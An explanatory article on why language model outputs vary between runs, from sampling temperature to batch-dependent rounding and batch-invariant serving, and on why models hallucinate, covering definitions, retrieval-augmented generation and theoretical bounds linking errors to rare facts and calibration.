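# Variation and hallucination in language model outputs, and how far retrieval can tie them to evidence

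## How a language model chooses words, and how retrieval supplies evidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from everything before it. People who rely on this text face two problems. The same question can get different answers on different runs, and an answer can present invented things as fact, which researchers call hallucination. The two problems have separate causes, and a setting that removes most of the variation can leave hallucinations as frequent as before or make them more frequent. The usual remedy for hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

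### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, the words and parts of words that make up its fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in that vocabulary. The score can be positive or negative, and it is higher for tokens that fit the text so far. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

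p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one. The lower the temperature, the wider the gaps between scores before the exponential is applied.

If a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0, then at temperature T = 1 the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probability of A is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67.

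| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) | Chance that two independent draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 39% |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities, because two draws agree when both give A, both give B or both give C. At T = 1, an ordinary setting, two runs of this toy model choose different first tokens about half the time, even though the model and the question are the same.

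Choosing a token at random according to these probabilities is sampling. The alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Setting the temperature to zero means greedy decoding by convention, because the formula itself would divide by zero, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out. (Commercial services can still vary a little at temperature zero, for reasons that lie in the arithmetic and not in any random draw.)

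Three other settings are common. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a p of 0.9 at T = 1 would keep A and B above and drop C. A random seed sets the starting point of the random number generator, so the same seed gives the same draws if everything else stays the same.

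Small differences then grow, because each new token joins the text from which the model computes the next scores. If every step had the odds in the top row of the table, two runs would match for twenty tokens in a row only about once in 200 tries. Matches are more likely in real text, since many steps have one nearly certain continuation. But a single step can change the outcome. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support program at T = 1, the token for looking up an order has a probability of 0.64 and the token for escalating the case has 0.20, so one draw decides whether the software checks a database or passes the customer to a human.

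### False statements and unsupported ones

A token scores highly because it fits the patterns the model learned in training, and the softmax formula includes no measure of truth. A fluent but false statement can fit those patterns very well, especially when training has rewarded guessing over giving no answer.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent output that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. This definition covers two different faults. Their example of the first is "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Dammam", which is false because the capital is Riyadh. In their example of the second, a model is given a source text about the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. It names the author correctly but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that is not in the source. The date may well be right,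 but this is still an unsupported statement, meaning one that the supplied source does not back, whether or not it is true.

The word has shifted between these two senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it described output detached from the source sentence. Summarization researchers used it in a similar sense. As models became more capable, the meaning widened to cover anything untrue. The paper gives the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would mark that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might mark it as correct.

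*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate terms for two kinds of fault. It reserves "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and uses "factuality" for agreement with the world. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document states that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and a model asked where the document says they were held answers "Paris", the answer is true of the world but conflicts with the input.

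The choice of definition changes what a measured improvement means. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures, and propose that evaluators state which body of facts counts as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Under their rule, a claim is a hallucination only if it is false according to the chosen reference. A claim that the reference cannot settle, like the 1797 date, counts as unknown, whereas Alansari and Luqman would count it as a hallucination. A model that adds unverifiable detail to its answers could therefore score well under Liu and colleagues' rule and badly under Alansari and Luqman's. The broad definition (content that is presented as fact and is false or lacks support) is fine for everyday use, but a percentage means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers counted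 false claims, unsupported claims or both.

### Repeatable answers and true answers

Reducing variation does not necessarily make a model's answers more accurate. If token A in the table begins a false answer and token B begins the true one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of runs that begin the false answer from 67% to 87%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%. The runs become more consistent because more of them start with the same error.

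A model's answers to the same question can differ in wording alone or in substance. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both. The answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are worded differently but are all correct. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, however, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers with the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes with G12D, which is wrong.

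Farquhar and colleagues' method samples ten answers to a question, groups those that imply one another and so share a meaning, and measures how widely the answers scatter across the groups. Over 30 pairings of models and tasks, the resulting score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a score that treated every rewording as a disagreement. Variation in meaning therefore gives some information about error, at least in the 2023-era models tested. The method cannot catch a model that has learned a common misconception from its training text and repeats it every time, a limit that Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly.

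### How retrieval-augmented generation works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave RAG its name. The procedure has changed since, and *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes its current standard form.

First, before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used passages of 80 to 140 tokens in its tests. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests 300 to 500 tokens, with some overlap so that ideas aren't cut in half. Errors can start at this step, because a cut can split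 an answer in two, and a filter that discards very short passages can discard the answer with them.

Second, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (384 in the *Systems-Level Analysis* tests). The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

Third comes the question. The same embedding model turns it into a vector q, and the retriever, the component that selects passages, ranks every passage vector d by its closeness to q. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

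cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

Fourth, software adds the k best passages to the prompt. Kim and colleagues give an example with k = 3, where the question is by what percentage a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. The retriever returns one passage with the 2023 revenue of $8 million, another with the 2024 revenue of $10 million, and a third about the company's headquarters in Zurich. The third passage doesn't help answer the question, but a plain top-k rule always returns k passages, even if some are irrelevant.

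Fifth, the model generates its answer, here "Revenue increased by 25%", from the question and the passages together, using the token-by-token process described above. Retrieval changes the text from which the model computes its scores. If retrieval works, the tokens that the evidence supports get higher scores, but the model still chooses each token by a random draw.

The 2020 system differed at the last two steps. It produced a separate set of probabilities for each retrieved passage and then averaged them, giving more weight to passages closer to the question:

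p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Lewis and colleagues also trained the question encoder and the answer generator together. Most systems today combine a ready-made embedding model with a ready-made language model and put all k passages into one prompt.

To test whether retrieval made output more factual, Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue from their system and one from a similar model without retrieval. The raters judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other version in 7.1%. On a separate set of real search-engine questions, the system answered 11.8% correctly in cases where no retrieved passage contained the right answer, so those answers had to come from what the model had stored during training. In the other 88% of those cases, the output did not match the reference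 answer, even though a user would have seen it come from a system that had just searched Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues write that a model cannot make up for information that the retriever missed. This is right for a private document such as a patient's record but, as they allow, less so for general knowledge.

Evaluators often use a measure called faithfulness to check whether an answer sticks to its retrieved passages. Kim and colleagues define it as the share of an answer's statements that the passages support. The revenue answer makes one statement, which the two revenue passages support, so its faithfulness is 1.0, and it would be 1.0 even if the company's accounts were wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, as the share of whole answers that the passages support in full. If each of ten answers contains nine supported statements and one unsupported statement,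 the set scores 0.9 on the first definition and zero on the second.

### Similar meaning or exact match

Ranking by vectors is good at matching text that says the same thing in different words. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) gives the example of a search for a "PS5" with "1TB" of storage, where the matching record reads "PlayStation 5" and "1000GB". A keyword search finds no words in common between the two, but their vectors lie close together.

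The same blurring is harmful when a single character matters. An embedding model compresses a whole passage into one list of numbers, which keeps the general meaning but often loses rare names and serial numbers, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains. Embedding models also handle ordinary numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 test questions, such as who owns more than 15% of a company, each with two candidate answers that differ only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. Thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, when chance is 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. The test sentences were synthetic and came from finance, but Deng and colleagues note that blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110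 raise the same difficulty in a clinical note.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compares three sentences about how much of the cancer drug erlotinib it takes to inhibit its target. They are almost identical, except that one gives 10 nanomolar, one 20 and one 50, each from a different trial. Their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.97. On a benchmark of 40 such documents in ten groups of four near-duplicates, similarity search put the right document first 20% of the time. Picking at random within the correct group would give 25%. The benchmark is small and deliberately hard, so it shows how similarity search can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails in general.

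Exact-match lookup avoids this problem. It fetches a record by its identifier, such as a drug code or a part number, and returns either that record or nothing, never a similar one. A misspelled code or an unlisted brand name therefore finds nothing, but this failure is at least easy to see. Van Duijn and colleagues advise builders to store passages in two forms, one for matching exact terms and one for matching meaning. They also advise querying tables with a database language such as SQL, because cutting a table into passages breaks the links between its rows and columns.

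### What curation and annotation add

A retriever can only choose among the documents it has. In a curated knowledge base, responsible people have chosen and checked the contents. This makes a statement that is faithful to its source more likely to be correct, which faithfulness alone does not guarantee. In an annotated knowledge base, people have added labels or fields to the entries, such as a drug code, a type of hazard or a category of harm. These help the retriever find the right entry. If each erlotinib sentence had a field for the phase of its trial, a query for phase 2 would return only the 20-nanomolar figure, regardless of the sentences' vectors. Labels do not correct a wrong entry, though, and a carefully checked collection of guidelines may have no labels.

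*PRISMA* (2026), a design for managing pharmaceutical knowledge, has elements of both. A language model divides a drug's package insert into labelled sections, such as indications, contraindications, dosing and adverse reactions, and a human validates each assertion before it enters the knowledge base. Neither checking nor retrieval can supply information that the insert lacks. The insert for the painkiller Novalgina, for example, contains nothing about patients with G6PD deficiency, an enzyme disorder that is known to matter for other painkillers. The right response in such cases is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence is missing. Van Duijn and colleagues make abstention part of the generation step. In most systems, however, it is only an instruction in the prompt, and a confident sentence about dosing can still score higher than an abstention.

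## One prompt run 1,000 times at temperature zero

At temperature zero a model always takes its most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of this. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

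All 1,000 texts share their first 102 tokens, which end with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 runs continue with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is a borough of New York City, so both are true and this variation is not hallucination. The 8 "New York City" runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the 992 "Queens" runs must have split later into at least 72. The lab counted distinct texts but did not check the biographies for errors, so the figure of 80 measures only variation.

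### From rounding to a different word

The cause starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and drop whatever doesn't fit. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. As a result, the order of addition matters. Thinking Machines Lab's extreme example uses 0.1 and 10^20, a one followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

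0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

The 0.1 is too small to register next to 10^20, so adding the two loses it. If the large numbers cancel first, the 0.1 survives. The lab also added eight numbers that should total zero, in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all within 10^-16 of zero.

A model performs billions of additions for each token, and their order depends on how busy the server is. Servers group requests from many users into batches because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models work more efficiently that way. More traffic means bigger batches, and how the software splits up the sums depends on batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the row is alone in its batch, two processors share it so that neither sits idle, and the sum is (a + b) + (c + d). When four rows arrive together, each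 processor takes whole rows and adds straight through, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d and rounds differently.

Rounding differences usually don't change the output, because the most probable token leads by more than rounding can shift. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the rest of each text followed from that choice.

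Even rare flips add up over a long answer. Suppose two runs that have matched so far have a 99% chance of matching on the next token. The chance that they still match after 200 tokens is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per token, the chance is 82% after 200 tokens and 37% after 1,000, the length of the Feynman texts.

In practice, agreement between runs is less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then ran them again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

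### Why parallel threads are not the cause

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit every time. The calculation involved both rounding and many threads (small streams of calculation, which a GPU runs by the thousands at once). This suggests that the explanation many engineers know, that the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first, is incomplete.

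Threads race only if the software lets each one add to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Programmers can avoid this with little loss of speed, and a typical pass through a language model contains no such step. The server therefore returns exactly the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests. An individual user sees variation because other people's requests change the batch size. The lab notes that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

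The lab uses Yuan and colleagues' paper as its example of the thread explanation, but the paper's measurements do not depend on that explanation. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, all of which can change the order of addition without any race between threads.

### Three ways to get the same answer

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the computation batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. The lab rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest to rewrite. Standard software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250, one per processor, and use a different number of blocks when the load changes. The lab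 fixed the size of the blocks instead, so 1,000 tokens always make three blocks of 256 and one of 232.

With the new routines, all 1,000 Feynman runs produced the same text. The lab measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Standard software took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 with an improved attention routine, still 62% longer than the standard software. Later that month, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers, reported an average slowdown of 34%.

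Making one request repeatable can slow the others in its batch, which an average slowdown doesn't show. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Because the slower routines had to process the whole batch, total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. The ten users who didn't need repeatable answers would also have lost more than half their speed.

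Their own system, LLM-42, writes tokens in the normal fast way and checks them afterwards. To check, it runs the same model over a fixed number of recent tokens, so the additions always happen in the same order. The server releases matching tokens to the user. At the first mismatch, it uses the checker's token instead, discards the rest and continues from there. Checking takes little time because the model can process existing tokens in parallel, whereas it must write new ones one at a time. In the same 11-request test, the server produced 911 tokens a second, 2% below normal speed. Across eight workloads in which every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 never recomputed more than 11% of the tokens.

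CORUN, from Zhao and colleagues, prevents the differences instead of repairing them. It processes each prompt alone, so no other prompt can affect the arithmetic. When it generates answers, it keeps the batch at 256 places and fills the empty ones with dummy tokens. This works because most standard routines give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed size. On three large models, CORUN produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant software.

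Zhao and colleagues also prove that their method gives the same output whatever else is in the batch, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Their experiment gives weaker support, because they ran only 32 prompts on each model and compared at most 8 tokens per answer, while the Feynman texts first differed at token 103. However, the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly, which is a more sensitive test than comparing words.

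LLM-42 suits a public chatbot where one request in fifty must be repeatable, because the other forty-nine skip the check. CORUN suits a large benchmark run in which every answer must be repeatable and hundreds are in progress at once. It is a poor choice for a single user, because with only one request active it ran slower than batch-invariant software once the batch had more than 64 places, nearly all of them filled with dummies.

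### Numerical precision and reasoning models

Flips also become rarer when the computer rounds less. Most models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which stores 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part. Another 16-bit format, FP16, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Yuan and colleagues tested all three with greedy decoding. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes.

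The largest effect was in a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is equivalent to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a much larger test, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16. Even so, its output text differed between set-ups on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

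Reasoning models have more chances to diverge because they write more. Yuan and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens per answer and gave ordinary models 2,048. The reasoning models also had many near-ties between the top two tokens. In BF16, the length of the DeepSeek model's answer to an AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. A researcher trying to show that a new method shortens reasoning could therefore mistake the effect of a hardware change for an improvement.

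FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes an adjustment with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to response time on one type of GPU, but it too only reduces the differences between outputs. Higher precision makes flips rarer, but not impossible, on any hardware. Batch invariance prevents them as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

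A flip like the one that swapped one true birthplace for another can therefore also change whether an answer is right. This happens in commercial services too. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with every setting chosen to make the output repeatable. Accuracy still differed by up to 15% from run to run.

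The numerical effect still matters at temperatures above zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) batched the same questions with different sets of other questions and recorded token probabilities instead of the output words. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar across the four models. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model with fewer near-ties between tokens, or with shorter answers, will look more stable even if its arithmetic is no more exact.

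### What software and commercial services offer

Anyone who runs an open model can now turn on batch invariance. In vLLM, another popular serving program, it is an optional setting that the developers still label beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models they have verified it on, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which is off by default. Both programs also support repeatable sampling above temperature zero if the user fixes the random seed.

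Commercial services promise their customers less. Anthropic tells developers that even at temperature 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic". OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023, and its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs". It also added a fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters the systems behind the model. OpenAI has since archived the guide, and developers in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* write that the setting is now deprecated in one of the company's main interfaces. For OpenAI models on the Azure cloud, Microsoft's *Reproducible output* offers a "best effort" with no guarantee, and adds that a higher limit on answer length generally makes the output less repeatable.

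None of the three companies promises identical outputs. An organisation that must be able to regenerate an answer exactly therefore has to run an open model itself and keep its hardware and software unchanged. If it only needs to know what the model wrote, it can save the text.

### Whether determinism is desirable

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that making models deterministic by default is a mistake. A model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a single fixed answer hides all the others. They make four claims:

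- Scoring one fixed answer per question rewards models for memorizing a benchmark.
- Greedy decoding hides abilities that appear only when a model tries several times.
- It reduces many possible lines of reasoning to one, which may be fragile.
- It makes models look safer than they are, because rare harmful answers never come up.

The safety claim is the most persuasive. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time when it samples. Greedy decoding may never produce that answer, however often a tester repeats the prompt. With 300 independent samples, the tester has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of seeing it at least once. A developer would learn little from a test at temperature zero about a product that runs at temperature 1.

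Joshi and colleagues' experiment on robustness is less convincing. They gave 17 models four standard language-understanding tests, along with reworded versions of the questions, and compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten samples at temperature 0.7. They measured robustness as accuracy on the reworded questions divided by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.85 to 0.91 with the vote and 0.79 to 0.82 with the greedy answer. But some or all of the gain may come from voting over ten answers instead of using one.

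The comparison also has little bearing on batch invariance. A batch-invariant server can draw ten varied answers with ten different seeds, take the vote, and reproduce all ten the next day. SGLang recommends different seeds for this purpose. Joshi and colleagues criticize relying on a single greedy answer, and that criticism applies just as well to a server whose arithmetic varies. In their own recipe example, rounding determines whether the next ingredient is eggs or butter. Such variation is a poor substitute for sampling because it depends on other users' traffic and nobody chose how much of it there should be.

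Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression tests (which check that an update has not broken anything) and some scientific audits. But they object to making it the norm, and would rather have stable probabilities and stable meaning. If the goal is stable meaning, the split between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" hardly matters.

Differences between runs can matter a great deal to auditors. Gond and colleagues list evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests as work that needs outputs identical to the last bit. If an inspector replays a request and gets a different answer, the provider may have changed the model, or the server may have been busier. Fu and colleagues point to a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Random differences make that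 comparison harder.

Exact reproducibility can also help in training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers, and the software that generates the answers often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the model. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's scores collapsed partway through training when this difference was left uncorrected. Making the two programs match to the last bit prevented the collapse, and so did a standard statistical correction.

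Gond and colleagues agree with Joshi and colleagues that creative work benefits from variety, so LLM-42 makes determinism optional for each request. Once seeds can supply that variety, the main remaining argument against determinism is its computing overhead, which the systems of 2026 have already reduced considerably.

### Where agents vary

Exact arithmetic removes only some of the variation between runs of an agent, a program in which a language model plans, uses tools such as databases, and acts on the results. Hydari and Iqbal describe six layers at which two runs can differ.

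| Layer | What can differ | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | The random draws | Keep the model, prompt, settings and seed the same |
| Running the model | Batch size, precision, model version | Control the servers and software; a seed is usually not enough |
| Building the prompt | Retrieved passages, memory, available tools | Save the finished prompt and reuse it |
| Interpreting the output | Format checks, retries, time limits | Keep the surrounding software and its rules the same |
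| Tools and environment | Database entries, web pages, the time, people's replies | Replay recorded results |
| Business outcome | Refunds, customer routing, code changes | No direct control; record and measure whole runs |

Temperature zero removes only the random sampling of tokens. An agent that handles refunds can write the same database query on two days and act differently because the customer's order has changed in between. A tool can also time out, or the provider can update the model.

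Small differences in text also matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. A reader might not notice the extra word, but the query returns a different list of customers. They advise developers to check such actions before the software carries them out, and to record the prompt, tool results and retries as well as the final answer. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the model responded differently to the same information or received different information. The record matters for systems that use retrieval too. If the retriever returns different passages the second time, the model receives a different prompt, and even batch-invariant software will not make the answers match.

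## Invented birthdays and the incentive to guess

Batch-invariant software makes a model repeat its answer exactly, even when the answer is false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain where false answers come from. In its first example, from May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

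They argue that a model learns in pretraining to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and that this leads it to make false statements even if every document is true. Later training could remove these errors, they say, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, with an experiment on newer models.

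### Generating true statements and recognizing them

A model that generates only true statements must in effect be able to tell true from false, because it has to give the false ones almost no probability. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing generation with a yes-or-no test. Half the statements in the test are valid ones from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The result is:

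err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements.
- δ measures calibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements that it rates above 1/|E| and how often those same statements occur in the source of the training data.

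Suppose a model has never seen Kalai's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

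The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates any that it wrongly accepts with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The model can also wrongly reject true statements. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the source of the training data does. True statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, since each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones.

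### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a date it has not seen. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues replace the classification error with the singleton rate, which is easier to count. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should give false dates for at least about 20% of birthday questions.

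A large model may have memorized the birthdays that appeared once, so its errors need not be about those. Their number still indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of birthday questions will concern someone whose date the model has never seen.

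The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The third term allows for chance and is large unless N is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million examples and at least 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

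The result assumes that the training data contains no false statements, that the questions come from the same source as the data, and that each fact has only one written form. It also assumes that the right answers are random and independent, so nothing else about a person hints at their birthday. Real data contains errors and states the same fact in several ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate.

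The most important assumption is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The bound depends only on a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold, which pretraining tends to produce. If scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together would improve the model's predictions, training would already have scaled them. Later training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models and does not set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

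*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. The researchers then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both findings fit the theory, although a simulation leaves out much of what happens in a commercial model.

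Language models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. A related reasoning model spells the word out and counts correctly. False references to books and articles are also a common kind of hallucination, even though most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. The general bound covers both cases, but the singleton rate would not have predicted either.

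### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, two of the same researchers, proved a similar bound for arbitrary facts, without questions or abstention. The 2025 paper argues that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. Its counterexample is a program with a table of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and so never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated. It says "I don't know" far more often than that reply appears in the training text, so δ is large and the bound falls to zero or below.

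In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination "all the way down to zero". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, makes the same point and adds that it may be easier for a small model to detect its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with some ability has to estimate its confidence each time.

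*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) summarizes the opposing argument from the theory of computation, which is that no computable model can match every computable function that might define the right answers. A general-purpose model will therefore fail on some inputs, and Gumaan concludes that nobody is likely to eliminate hallucination entirely. But, as Gumaan also specifies, such a failure is a hallucination only if the model answers instead of declining. Both sides can accept that no model will answer every question correctly, but they differ on whether a model can stay useful while declining the questions it would get wrong.

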